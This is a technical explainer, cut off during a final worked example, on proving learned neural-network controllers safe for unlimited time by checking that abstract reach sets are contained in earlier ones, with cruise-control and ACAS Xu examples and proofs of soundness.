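# Proving a learned controller safe for unlimited time by checking that its reach sets are contained in earlier ones

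## What does the verifier compute, and what is it trying to prove?

A learned controller is a neural network that reads measurements from a physical system and chooses the system's next action at regular intervals. Engineers train such networks to steer vehicles and robots, often by trial and error in simulation. Safety verification tries to prove mathematically that the controlled system never enters a state its designers have ruled out, such as a collision. Good scores in training are a poor substitute for this proof. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, that these networks are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to unfamiliar conditions and can fail on maliciously altered inputs.

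The verifier is a program that can prove a system safe by following sets of states instead of single runs. It begins with all possible starting states and computes a set that encloses every state the system can reach after one step, then after two steps, and so on. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, and the newest one eventually lies inside the earlier ones, the system is safe however long it runs.

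### The closed loop

The physical system is called the *plant*, and the verifier works on a mathematical model of it. The plant's condition at any moment is its *state*, a list of real numbers such as positions and speeds. Time advances in discrete steps. In each step the controller receives an observation of the state and picks an action, the plant moves to a new state, and the round begins again. In the notation of Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, whose method is the central case here, one round is

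$$y_t = g(x_t) + d_t, \qquad a_{t+1} = \sigma(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_{t+1}) + c_{t+1}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $g$ extracts from it the quantities that the sensors measure. The observation disturbance $d_t$ is sensor error, so $y_t$ is what the network receives. The learned controller $\sigma$ scores each of a finite list of actions and takes the one with the highest score. The function $f$ is the plant's law of motion, and the control disturbance $c_t$ covers anything that makes the plant deviate from the motion that $f$ predicts. A *trajectory* is the resulting infinite sequence of alternating states and actions.

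The disturbances $d_t$ and $c_t$ come from fixed sets $D$ and $C$, and the starting state $x_0$ comes from a set of initial states $X_0$. Training needs probabilities over these sets because a simulator has to draw samples from them. The proof doesn't use the probabilities, so a sensor error in $D$ that occurs once in a million steps counts as much as a common one.

For this kind of analysis, Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), adds the restrictions that the controller has no memory of earlier steps and never picks its action at random. The next state then depends only on the current state and the disturbances, so the verifier does not need to track how the system reached it.

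Checking the network alone would not be enough. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) observe in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that a network in a control loop is in effect recurrent, because its past decisions affect its later inputs. For example, a proof that the network brakes whenever the measured distance is under 10 m does not show whether braking at 10 m is early enough. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, also distinguishes between using tools to check a network in isolation and determining whether the loop stays safe over time.

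### Adaptive cruise control

The recurring example is adaptive cruise control, in the version of Bacci and colleagues. Two cars drive along a straight road, the lead car at a constant 28 m/s. The learned controller drives the car behind, called *ego*, and can either accelerate or brake, both at 1 m/s². Every tenth of a second it reads the distance to the lead car and ego's speed. These readings are exact in one variant and off by up to 0.05 in another.

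The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each car, six numbers in total. Each step adds 0.1 times the speed to the position and 0.1 times the acceleration to the speed, so a decision to brake changes ego's speed one step later and its position one step after that. The *bad set* $B$, which the system must never reach, contains every state with $x_{\text{lead}} \le x_{\text{ego}}$, where the distance between the cars is zero or negative.

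A positive distance now does not guarantee a positive distance later. Suppose the ego car is doing 36 m/s and is 20 m behind a lead car doing 28 m/s. Even under full braking, the ego car takes 8 seconds to slow to the lead car's speed, and it gains about 32 m on the lead car in that time. The initial state is outside the bad set, but every trajectory from it enters the bad set. A related cruise control model in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) therefore requires both a positive distance $p$ and $2bp \ge v^2$, where $v$ is the difference in speed and $b$ is the strongest available braking. With $b = 1$ and $v = 8$, the minimum distance is the same 32 m.

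The same calculation reveals an inconsistency in the 2021 paper. Bacci and colleagues remark that an agent that always brakes is trivially safe. Their experiments start ego at 0 to 10 m, travelling at 36 m/s, and the lead car at 40 to 50 m. Under the printed equations, if the cars start at the smallest gap, 30 m, ego hits the lead car in just under six seconds even if it brakes immediately. No controller could therefore be safe on that initial set, yet they report proofs of safety for most of their agents. The most likely explanation seems to be an error in the printed numbers. The problem still works as an illustration, but the exact ranges may be wrong.

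### Safe for how long?

Bacci and colleagues call a system safe if $x_t \notin B$ for all $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ on every trajectory, from each initial state and under each possible sequence of disturbances. The system is unsafe if some trajectory enters $B$ after a finite number of steps, and listing those steps proves it unsafe. A finite trajectory can't prove safety in the same way, because one that has avoided $B$ for a million steps may still enter it on the next.

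Most verifiers prove safety only for a bounded number of steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) report in *Closing the Loop* that their new verifier significantly improves on the state of the art, but their definition of the system includes a number of steps $T$. They call the system safe if every trajectory reaches a goal set within $T$ steps and none meets an unsafe state in that time. This suits a task that ends, such as parking, but cruise control has no natural end. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) open *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* with another task that has no natural end, in which a car in a crosswind must never leave the road, given that the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor errs by at most 0.25. They write that automated tools for the closed loop usually stop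 at a bounded horizon, that performance falls off quickly as the horizon grows, and that such tools would not help prove the crosswind claim.

Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, goes further and denies that a check of bounded length is a proof, since it can miss errors that occur after the bound. That is a little harsh, because the check does prove a claim about $T$ steps. It is misleading only when someone reads it as a claim about all future steps.

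Training has the same limit. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced these controllers, proceeds in episodes, and Bacci and colleagues capped each cruise control episode at 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving. A controller could alternate between accelerating and braking so that ego averages 28.01 m/s and gains a centimetre per second on the lead car. If ego starts 10 m behind, it is still 9 m behind when the episode ends. A reward of one point for every step without a crash would total the full 1,000, even though ego would crash at about step 10,000 if it kept driving.

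A more demanding reward would barely penalize the fault. Bacci and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty of 0.02 times the squared deviation from a target distance. With a target of 10 m, the drifting controller would lose about 7 of its 1,000 points. Longer episodes would expose this controller but not one that averages 28.001 m/s, and for any cap on episode length, some drift is too slow to be detected. Even a cap of thousands of steps can cover little time. In another of their benchmarks, a pole balanced on a moving cart, an episode could last 8,000 steps, which is 8 seconds at the finer of the two time steps they used.

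Even within the cap on their length, episodes sample only some of the starting states and disturbances. A search for failures also covers only some of them, so finding no crash doesn't prove the controller safe, although finding one proves it unsafe. Bacci and colleagues therefore see proofs over unlimited time as useful both for safety and for showing that training produced a strategy that keeps working beyond the length of the episodes.

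### Why a larger set is good enough

The obvious plan would be to compute exactly which states the system can reach and compare them with $B$. Write $F(S)$ for the set of all states that the system can be in one step after some state in $S$:

$$F(S) = \{\, f(x, \sigma(g(x)+d)) + c \;:\; x \in S,\ d \in D,\ c \in C \,\}.$$

This is the *one-step map*. The reachable states are those in $X_0$, $F(X_0)$, $F(F(X_0))$ and so on.

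There are usually infinitely many initial states, so a verifier cannot list their successors one at a time. For some plants, each step can be described exactly. The networks in question use ReLU neurons, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so they turn a polyhedron (a region with flat faces) into a finite union of polyhedra. But the number of polyhedra can grow with every step. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verifier for neural networks, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) enclose even the set reachable after a single step in a box.

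Schilling and Zimmermann proved that, over unlimited time, no algorithm can decide for every system of this kind whether it reaches a given set of states. This holds even when the plant only returns the controller's output as the next state. In their construction, the state is three numbers, a line number and two counters, and each pass through the network executes one line of a small program. The system reaches the target set exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

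The way out is to compute sets that are too large. A *post operator* is a computation that takes a set $S$ and returns a set $\text{post}(S)$ with $F(S) \subseteq \text{post}(S)$. It may add states that the system cannot reach, but it never leaves out one that it can. Starting from $X_0$, the verifier computes

$$X_{t+1} = \text{post}(X_t).$$

Each $X_t$ is an *abstract reach set* that contains every state reachable after exactly $t$ steps. This follows by induction. $X_0$ contains all initial states. If $X_t$ contains the system's state at step $t$, then $F(X_t)$ contains the state at step $t+1$, and so does $X_{t+1}$, because it contains all of $F(X_t)$.

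If $X_t$ and $B$ have no state in common, no trajectory is in the bad set at step $t$. The converse fails because an overlap between $X_t$ and $B$ may consist entirely of states that the post operator added. Such an overlap is called a *false alarm*. The procedure of Bacci and colleagues therefore reports any overlap as inconclusive, since proving danger would require an actual trajectory that enters $B$. The set of added states can also grow, because the next application of the post operator has to enclose their successors too.

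Reasoning with computable supersets comes from the analysis of computer programs, where Cousot and Cousot's *Abstract interpretation* (1977) gave it a general theory. In 2021, Bacci and colleagues claimed to be the first to apply it automatically and soundly to neural networks controlling a dynamical system over unlimited time.

### Templates

Bacci and colleagues represent the sets used by the post operator as polyhedra whose faces can point only in directions chosen in advance, a technique from *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming* by Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna. With the directions fixed, the verifier can enclose a set, or test whether one polyhedron lies inside another, by maximising linear expressions under linear constraints, which standard software does efficiently.

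A *template* $\Delta$ is a finite list of directions, each of them a vector $\delta$. For a convex set $S$ (one without dents or holes), let $\rho_S(\delta)$ be the largest value that the scalar product $\langle \delta, x\rangle$ takes on $S$, or more precisely its least upper bound. This number records how far $S$ extends in the direction $\delta$. The *template polyhedron* of $S$ is the set of all $x$ with

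$$\langle \delta, x \rangle \le \rho_S(\delta) \quad \text{for every } \delta \in \Delta.$$

The template polyhedron of a set $S$ is the smallest polyhedron that encloses $S$ and whose faces are each perpendicular to one of the template's directions. An abstract reach set is generally a union of several such polyhedra, because the network may output different actions in different parts of the previous set.

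For a two-dimensional example, let $e$ be ego's position and $l$ the lead car's, both in metres. Suppose ego is between 0 and 10 and the lead car is 5 to 7 m ahead of it. In the $(e, l)$ plane, these states form a slanted parallelogram with corners $(0,5)$, $(0,7)$, $(10,15)$ and $(10,17)$. Three templates enclose it as follows.

| Template | Expressions with an upper and a lower bound | Resulting bounds | Distances $l-e$ in the enclosure |
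|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | $e$, $l$ | $0 \le e \le 10$, $5 \le l \le 17$ | −5 to 17 |
| Octagon | $e$, $l$, $e+l$, $l-e$ | as above, with $5 \le e+l \le 27$ and $5 \le l-e \le 7$ | 5 to 7 |
| Custom | $l-e$ | $5 \le l-e \le 7$ | 5 to 7 |

The rectangle bounds each position separately and so loses the relation between them. This causes a false alarm, because the rectangle contains the point $(10, 5)$, where ego is 5 m past the lead car, although the distance in the original set is never under 5 m. The octagon reproduces the parallelogram exactly, but only because the sides of this set happen to be parallel to sides of the octagon.

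The custom template gives an infinite strip containing every pair of positions with the right distance between the cars, however far down the road they are. The strip is the largest of the three sets, but it rules out a collision just as well as the octagon does. The template that Bacci and colleagues designed for cruise control also leaves absolute position unbounded. It bounds the distance between the cars, the difference in their speeds, the lead car's speed and ego's acceleration.

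If both cars drive on for one step at 28 m/s, each moves 2.8 m. The octagon moves with them and extends beyond its previous outline, as it will at every later step. The strip doesn't move, so it stays inside the set before it, as the test for unlimited time requires.

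## Why does containment in earlier reach sets prove safety for all time?

In the method of Bacci and colleagues, the verifier stops with a proof of safety at the first step $k \ge 1$ for which both of these conditions hold:

$$X_k \subseteq X_0 \cup X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_{k-1} \qquad \text{(invariant)}$$

$$(X_0 \cup X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_k) \cap B = \emptyset \qquad \text{(safe)}$$

The condition marked "invariant", called the *coverage test*, passes when every state in the newest set already belongs to some earlier set. If the condition marked "safe" fails, the result is inconclusive. If no set intersects $B$ but the newest one contains a state not in any earlier set, the verifier computes another set, and this process is not guaranteed to end.

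Checks on the sets up to $X_k$ can settle what happens at every later step because the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbances. If a state in $X_k$ also belongs to, say, $X_3$, then $X_4$ already contains every state that can come next, whether a trajectory reaches that state at step 3 or at step $k$.

### The proof

Let $U = X_0 \cup X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_{k-1}$ and suppose that both conditions hold at step $k$. Then

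$$
\begin{aligned}
F(U) &= F(X_0) \cup \dots \cup F(X_{k-1}) && \text{because } F \text{ acts on each state separately} \\
&\subseteq \text{post}(X_0) \cup \dots \cup \text{post}(X_{k-1}) && \text{because post never leaves out a successor} \\
&= X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_k && \text{by the definition of } X_{t+1} \\
&\subseteq U && \text{because } U \text{ contains } X_1, \dots, X_{k-1} \text{ and, by the test, } X_k.
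\end{aligned}
$$

So no step of the system leads out of $U$. Since $U$ also contains $X_0$, it is an *inductive invariant*, a set that contains all the initial states and that no step leaves. Every trajectory starts in $U$, and if it is in $U$ at step $t$ then it is in $U$ at step $t+1$. By induction it is in $U$ at every step. No state of $U$ is in $B$, so the system is safe for unlimited time. (Once the coverage test has passed, there is no need to compare $X_k$ with $B$, because $X_k$ is part of $U$.)

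### What the post operator must guarantee

This proof requires only that the post operator be sound, meaning that $\text{post}(S)$ contains $F(S)$. If $\text{post}(S)$ includes too many extra states, the procedure can fail, but a completed proof is still correct.

The operator also doesn't have to be *monotone*. An operator is monotone if shrinking the input set never adds states to the computed set of successors. Monniaux (2009), in *A minimalistic look at widening operators*, makes the same point about program analysis. Textbook accounts usually assume monotone operators, but the correctness proof for the invariants never uses the assumption. His example of a non-monotone operator comes from bounding a product $xy$ by a linear expression, which an analyser can do by replacing either $x$ or $y$ with the interval of its possible values. Both replacements are sound, but one may be more precise,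 and a rule for choosing between them can select the less precise one. Tighter bounds on $x$ and $y$ may then lead to a looser result.

The operator of Bacci and colleagues can fail to be monotone because it encloses the successors of each polyhedron in $X_t$ separately. For example, with a rectangular template and a step that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, x+y)$, the segment from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ becomes a diagonal from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, and the smallest rectangle around the diagonal is the square $[-1,1]^2$. If the earlier sets contain the same segment as two separate halves, the verifier encloses their successors in two smaller squares, $[-1,0]^2$ and $[0,1]^2$, and neither contains the corner $(1,-1)$ of the large square.

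As a result, $X_{k+1}$ may extend outside $U$, and even overlap $B$, although the coverage test passed at step $k$. The proof is still valid because it doesn't use $X_{k+1}$. The operator added the states in $X_{k+1}$ that lie outside $U$, and no real trajectory leaves $U$. An engineer who computed a few more sets as an extra check could therefore discard a valid proof.

Soundness must hold for all of $X_t$, including states that the system never reaches. It isn't enough for each $X_t$ to contain the states reachable at step $t$. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step. The sets $X_1 = [1,2]$ and $X_2 = \{2\}$ both contain the true value at their step, and $X_2$ lies inside $X_1$, yet the counter grows without limit. The argument fails because $X_1$ also contains 2, which the counter can't reach at step 1, and the successor of 2, which is 3, is missing from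 $X_2$. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) calls an operator *globally sound* if it is sound for every abstract set it may receive, and the proof needs this property for each set in $U$.

This matters in practice because some verifiers compute several steps at once. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) joins several rounds of the control loop into one large neural network, so that the error from enclosing each intermediate set doesn't build up. A verifier that computed $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each directly from $X_0$ could have the same problem as in the counter example. It can avoid this by treating, say, five rounds as one long step. The coverage test then proves that the system is in $U$ at every fifth step, and the verifier must separately enclose the states reached in the four steps after each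 set in $U$ and compare them with $B$.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a similar lemma for the sets of states from which a system can reach a target in a given number of steps. If an over-approximation of one of these sets lies inside the set for a smaller number of steps, the union of the sets between them contains the sets for all larger numbers of steps. The containing set must be exact in that lemma, but the forward proof can use an over-approximation because $X_{j+1}$ encloses the successors of every state in $X_j$.

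### An example in the plane

Let the state be a pair of numbers $(x, y)$, and let one step of the closed loop, including the controller, send $(x, y)$ to $(2y,\ 0.3x)$. The initial states fill the square $X_0 = [-1,1]^2$, and a state is bad if $|x| \ge 3$. Each step maps a rectangle to another rectangle, so post can be exact on rectangles.

At step 1, $x$ can be anything from −2 to 2 and $y$ anything from −0.3 to 0.3, so

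$$X_1 = [-2,2] \times [-0.3,0.3].$$

This set avoids $B$. It fails the coverage test because it contains $(2, 0)$, which is outside the initial square. Applying the step again gives

$$X_2 = [-0.6,0.6] \times [-0.6,0.6],$$

which lies inside $X_0$. The test passes at $k = 2$, and the system is safe forever.

The invariant $U = X_0 \cup X_1$ is a cross made of the initial square $X_0$ and a long flat rectangle $X_1$ through its middle. A state in the square moves into the rectangle, and a state in the rectangle moves back into the square. For instance, $(1,1)$ goes to $(2, 0.3)$ and then to $(0.6, 0.6)$. Trajectories can leave the square, and the largest possible $|x|$ doubles at the first step, but every two steps shrink both coordinates to 60% of their former size.

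### Stricter tests

A verifier could use a simpler test than containment in the whole union, requiring $X_k$ to lie inside $X_0$, inside the previous set $X_{k-1}$, or inside at least one earlier set. All three tests are sound, since a set inside one of the earlier sets is also inside their union. They also need less computation. Checking whether one polyhedron lies inside another takes a few linear optimisations, but checking containment in a union is considerably harder because a polyhedron can lie inside the union without lying inside any one of its members.

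When $X_k$ lies inside a single set $X_j$, the union of $X_j$ to $X_{k-1}$ is an invariant, meaning a set that the system can't leave. The sets before $X_j$ describe a start-up phase that the system passes through once. If $j = k-1$, the invariant is just $X_{k-1}$, which is easier for an engineer to inspect or reuse.

However, a stricter test may never pass. In the plane example, the sets alternate between squares and flat rectangles. $X_2$ is too tall to fit inside $X_1$, and $X_3$ is too wide to fit inside $X_2$. Every two steps shrink both shapes by the same factor, so the pattern repeats and no set ever fits inside the one before it.

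Containment in a single earlier set can fail just as badly. Let the state be one number $x$, let each step send it to $-0.5x + c$ with a disturbance $c$ between −1 and 1, and let $X_0 = [-1, 4]$. Then

$$X_1 = [-3,\ 1.5], \qquad X_2 = [-1.75,\ 2.5], \qquad X_3 = [-2.25,\ 1.875].$$

$X_2$ extends past $X_0$ on the left and past $X_1$ on the right but lies inside their union, $[-3, 4]$, so the union test passes at $k = 2$. The later intervals approach $[-2, 2]$, and each extends past every earlier one at one end or the other, so the test against single sets never passes.

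| Test at step $k$ | Plane example | Interval example |
|---|---|---|
| $X_k$ inside $X_0$ | passes at $k=2$ | never passes |
| $X_k$ inside $X_{k-1}$ | never passes | never passes |
| $X_k$ inside some single earlier set | passes at $k=2$ | never passes |
| $X_k$ inside the union of all earlier sets | passes at $k=2$ | passes at $k=2$ |

Containment in $X_0$ is especially unsuitable for a controller designed to move the system out of $X_0$. In one of their cruise control examples, Bacci and colleagues start the cars 20 to 40 m apart and train the controller to keep a distance of 10 m. If it succeeds, the later reach sets include only distances near 10 m, so none of them is contained in $X_0$.

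### Working through a list of polyhedra

Earlier sets may already cover some of the polyhedra in $X_t$, even if they don't cover all of it. The test as written above makes no use of this. It carries all of $X_t$ forward until the whole of some $X_k$ lies inside the earlier sets. Bacci's thesis describes the computation in terms of single successors instead, and continues until every successor lies within the states already visited. One way to organise this uses a waiting list and a visited list:

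1. Put the polyhedra that make up $X_0$ on the waiting list. Leave the visited list empty.
2. Take a polyhedron $P$ off the waiting list. If it overlaps $B$, stop with an inconclusive result.
3. If the visited polyhedra together cover $P$, drop it. Otherwise, add $P$ to the visited list and put the polyhedra that make up $\text{post}(P)$ on the waiting list.
4. Go back to step 2 unless the waiting list is empty. If it is empty, the system is safe.

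To prove this correct, let $U$ be the union of the visited polyhedra when the waiting list runs out. Every polyhedron that was ever on the waiting list lies inside $U$. Either it joined the visited list, or the visited polyhedra covered it when the verifier dropped it, and they still do because the visited list only grows. So $U$ contains $X_0$, and $F(P) \subseteq \text{post}(P) \subseteq U$ for every visited $P$. Since $U$ is the union of these polyhedra, $F(U) \subseteq U$. No visited polyhedron overlaps $B$, because the verifier checked each one before adding it. Therefore $U$ is an inductive invariant that avoids the bad set.

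In step 3, the program must check whether the visited list covers $P$ before adding $P$ to the list. If it added $P$ first, the check would always succeed, because $P$ covers itself. The program would then drop every polyhedron without computing any successors, and it would report any system as safe if none of its initial states were bad.

For the plane example, the list version does the same work as before, visiting $X_0$ and $X_1$ and then dropping $X_2$. It saves work when the network chooses different actions in different parts of a set. Suppose the ego car brakes in one part of $X_t$ and accelerates in another. If the successors under braking fall inside visited polyhedra, the verifier only has to follow the successors under acceleration. The verifier also never computes the successors of a dropped polyhedron, so the post operator cannot enlarge them. This version stops no later than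 the test on whole sets if the verifier takes the oldest polyhedron first and the operator is monotone, including for sets covered jointly by several others.

The verifier can also shorten the visited list by deleting a polyhedron that the remaining ones cover. It must delete them one at a time, because if the list contains two identical polyhedra, each covers the other, and deleting both would leave a hole in the invariant. Bacci and colleagues report the number of polyhedra in their invariants after this pruning.

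This kind of search is older than learned controllers. *Ordered Counter-Abstraction* (2012) calls the version with a working set and a visited set a classical algorithm, and *Parallel Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems* (2016) gives a generic version with the same two lists for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. In *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition* (2019), the algorithm compares the sets after each jump with those it has already seen and continues only from the ones that fail the comparison. The toolbox in *JuliaReach* (2019) lets users make this comparison before or after merging several sets into their convex hull. Merging first leaves fewer sets to compare, but the hull may contain states that were in none of the original sets.

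### How the invariant relates to fixed points

Papers on this subject often say that the verifier has found a *fixed point*, and Bacci and colleagues call the step at which the test passes the time of fixpoint detection. To see how far this is accurate, define

$$\Phi(S) = X_0 \cup F(S),$$

the set of initial states together with everything that can follow a state in $S$. A fixed point is a set with $\Phi(S) = S$. An inductive invariant only has to satisfy $\Phi(S) \subseteq S$, which is why Monniaux also calls it a *post-fixpoint*.

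Let $R$ be the set of states that the system can reach at any step. It is the *least fixed point* of $\Phi$, which equals both the union of $X_0$, $F(X_0)$, $F(F(X_0))$ and so on, and the intersection of all inductive invariants. The set of all conceivable states is also an inductive invariant, as Monniaux points out, but it proves nothing because it includes the bad states. A safety proof requires an invariant that contains $R$ and no states in $B$.

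If post is exact, the $U$ that passes the test is $R$ itself, as in the plane example. If the verifier in that example instead rounds every bound outward to the next multiple of 0.5, it gets $X_1 = [-2,2] \times [-0.5,0.5]$. The next set is $[-1,1]^2$ again, so the test still passes at $k = 2$. The new invariant has a thicker horizontal bar and contains $(2, 0.5)$, which the system never reaches. It is not a fixed point, because applying $\Phi$ to it once without rounding gives back the original cross.

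The thicker bar makes no difference for the bad set $|x| \ge 3$. If the bad states were instead those with $x \ge 1.5$ and $y \ge 0.4$, the thicker bar would cause a false alarm, even though the exact cross proves the system safe.

The more traditional procedure in abstract interpretation keeps one growing abstract set instead of a union. In each round, it encloses the initial states and the successors of the current set in a single set of the permitted shape. *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) explains that if the procedure always uses the tightest such enclosure, it yields the smallest inductive invariant of that shape. For rectangles in the plane example, the result is $[-2,2] \times [-1,1]$, which avoids $|x| \ge 3$ but includes the four corner regions that the cross leaves out. Keeping a union avoids this loss of precision but requires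 storing more and more polyhedra.

### What the real system has to be like

The proof is about a mathematical model, so Bacci and colleagues describe a successful result as a certificate that the agent is safe with respect to a model. Whether the result applies to a real car depends on several assumptions that the verifier does not check.

The proof assumes that the car starts in $X_0$. In the plane example, $(1, 2)$ is outside the initial square and isn't bad, but its successor, $(4, 0.3)$, is. The argument also works for any trajectory that starts in $U$, so starting at $(2, 0.3)$ is safe too. The proof doesn't establish whether states outside $U$ are safe. In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues draw a related distinction between forward reach sets, which are mainly useful for a specific worst-case set of starting states, and backward reach sets, which show from which states in general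 safety is guaranteed.

The one-step map must also include everything the real system can do. In the cruise control model, the lead car always drives at 28 m/s. If a real lead car brakes, the system enters a state that the model can never reach, and the proof no longer applies. Adding braking to the model would broaden the guarantee, but the verifier would have more to prove. Even a modest addition can have a large effect. Bacci and colleagues proved 20 of 22 cruise control agents safe with exact sensor readings, within a time limit of 300 seconds each. With readings off by up to 0.05, they could prove only 5 of 22 safe. The other 17 aren't necessarily dangerous, since a failed proof may be due to a false alarm or the time limit, but a proof that assumes perfect sensors doesn't show that they are safe when the readings are slightly wrong.

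For some systems, nobody knows how to write down the whole model. A camera image of a car 5 m ahead depends on the weather, the light and the car's appearance, and there is no formula for the set of all such images. Cai and colleagues replace the camera with a second neural network, trained to generate images from the state of the system, and verify the loop that includes it. They acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. An invariant for their system covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may produce images outside that set.

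#### Memory and time

The controller must not have any memory outside the state. Suppose that the plant adds the controller's output to a number $x$, starting from 0, and that the controller outputs +1 and −1 alternately for ten steps and then +1 forever. If the verifier tracks only $x$, it computes $X_0 = \{0\}$, $X_1 = \{1\}$ and $X_2 = \{0\}$. The coverage test passes, but from step 10 onwards $x$ grows without limit. The controller's output depends on an internal step counter, so the same $x$ can have different successors, and no one-step map on $x$ alone describes this controller. If the state includes the counter, the system starts at $(0,0)$ and is at $(0,2)$ after two steps. This is a new state, so the test no longer passes.

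Real controllers do have this kind of memory. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, chooses which neural network to run based on the manoeuvre it last recommended. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, handle this by including the current command in the closed loop's state.

Anything that changes over time needs the same care. If an aircraft becomes lighter as it burns fuel, its mass has to be part of the state. The bad set must also stay fixed. Akinwande and colleagues let the unsafe states differ from step to step, which is harmless over a fixed number of steps but would be a mistake in a containment proof. Suppose a gate is open until step 100 and closed afterwards. A vehicle that drives back and forth through the gate may pass the coverage test at step 20 because its position was safe before, but the same position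 will be a collision after step 100. As with the aircraft's mass, the remedy is to add the time until the gate closes to the state.

#### Between the samples

The states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ describe the system only at the moments when the controller reads its sensors, so a proof about them could miss a collision that begins and ends between two readings.

This can happen in ACAS Xu. In the version that Clavière and colleagues study, the controller acts once per second. The drone flies at 700 feet per second and the other aircraft at 600, and they count as colliding if they come within 500 feet of each other. Head-on, they approach at 1,300 feet per second, so they can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between readings. For example, the other aircraft can be 650 feet ahead at one reading and 650 feet behind at the next, and neither reading shows the collision. Clavière and colleagues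 criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu because it evaluated the reachable states only at separate instants.

Their own method computes two enclosures for each control period. The first contains every state the system passes through during the period, and the second, which is tighter, contains the states at its end. The verifier compares the first with the bad set and starts the next period from the second. Dividing a period into shorter pieces and enclosing each separately makes the result more precise.

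Clavière and colleagues apply this to a 20-second encounter, but the same idea can extend the coverage test. Let $T_j$ be a set that contains every state the system can pass through during a control period that starts in $X_j$. Suppose that $X_k$ lies inside the union $U$ of the earlier sets and that none of $T_0, \ldots, T_{k-1}$ overlaps $B$. At every reading, the system is in some $X_j$ with $j < k$, so it stays in $T_j$ until the next reading and avoids $B$ at every moment. The coverage test only has to compare the sets at the readings.

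Methods that work in continuous time from the start don't have this problem. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) defines a set as robustly forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it at every real time $t \ge 0$ under any permitted disturbance. Bacci and colleagues, who treat only discrete steps, name continuous time as a possible extension of their work.

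In cruise control, if ego's acceleration is constant during each tenth of a second and never exceeds 1 m/s² in size, the distance between the cars can fall at most $1 \times 0.1^2 / 8$ m, or 1.25 mm, below the lower of the two neighbouring readings. The model's approximation of the motion can cause a larger error. At each step, the model moves ego by 0.1 times its speed at the start of the step, but a car that accelerates at 1 m/s² travels 5 mm further than this. Over eight seconds of such acceleration, the real car would end up 40 cm closer to the lead car than the modelled one. When ego brakes, the modelled car travels further than the real one, so the error is on the cautious side. To make the proof cover the real motion, the engineer could add up to 5 mm per step to ego's position through the control disturbance set $C$ and run the verifier again.

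## How is the next reach set computed when the controller is a neural network?

In the examples so far, one formula gave the successors of a whole set. A trained network may brake in one part of a set and accelerate in another, and the boundary between the parts depends on the weights of all its neurons. Bacci and colleagues therefore encode the network as constraints in an optimisation problem and use standard software to find how far the successors extend in each direction of the template.

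### One maximisation for each direction

The post operator goes through every combination of a polyhedron $P$ in the union $X_t$, an action $a$ and a case $f_i$ of the plant's law of motion. The cruise control benchmark has only one case. The bouncing ball benchmark has two, one for when the ball is in the air and one for when it reaches the ground and its velocity reverses. The controller can hit the ball downwards or do nothing, so there are four combinations for each polyhedron.

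For one combination and one template direction $\delta$, the verifier solves this problem:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \langle \delta, x^+ \rangle \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x \in P, \quad x \in \text{dom}\, f_i(\cdot, a), \\
& y = g(x) + d, \quad d \in D, \\
& \sigma(y) = a, \\
& x^+ = f_i(x, a) + c, \quad c \in C.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $x^+$ is its successor, and $\text{dom}\, f_i(\cdot,a)$ is the region where this case of the dynamics applies. The maximization covers all states in $P$ and permitted disturbances for which the network outputs action $a$ on the resulting observation. If the maximum is $m$, every successor in this combination lies in the half-space $\langle \delta, x^+\rangle \le m$. The intersection of these half-spaces over all directions is the template polyhedron of the successors, and the union of these polyhedra over all combinations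 is $X_{t+1}$. If no state in $P$ leads to action $a$, the constraints have no solution and the combination adds nothing to $X_{t+1}$.

The enclosure contains every successor, because each one comes from some polyhedron, action and case, and so satisfies that combination's constraints. It may also contain extra states, even if every maximum is exact. Suppose a network adds 0.4 to a number $x$ when $x$ is in $[1, 1.2]$ or $[1.8, 2]$, and takes a different action in between. The successors under the first action fill $[1.4, 1.6]$ and $[2.2, 2.4]$, but the enclosure is the whole interval $[1.4, 2.4]$.

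The cruise control template has eight directions and the controller has two actions, so each polyhedron needs up to 16 maximisations. With exact sensors, the average invariant consisted of 610 polyhedra after pruning, so an average run involved thousands of maximisations. These runs took 171 seconds on average.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Let the state be a single number $x$, which the controller observes exactly. Its network has two hidden neurons,

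$$h_1 = \max(x - 1,\ 0), \qquad h_2 = 0.5,$$

and passes their values on as the scores of two actions. If $h_1$ is larger, the controller halves $x$. Otherwise it adds 0.4. (The constant $h_2$ is an ordinary ReLU neuron with weight 0 and bias 0.5.) The initial set is $X_0 = [1, 2]$, and a state is bad if $x \le 0.5$ or $x \ge 2.5$.

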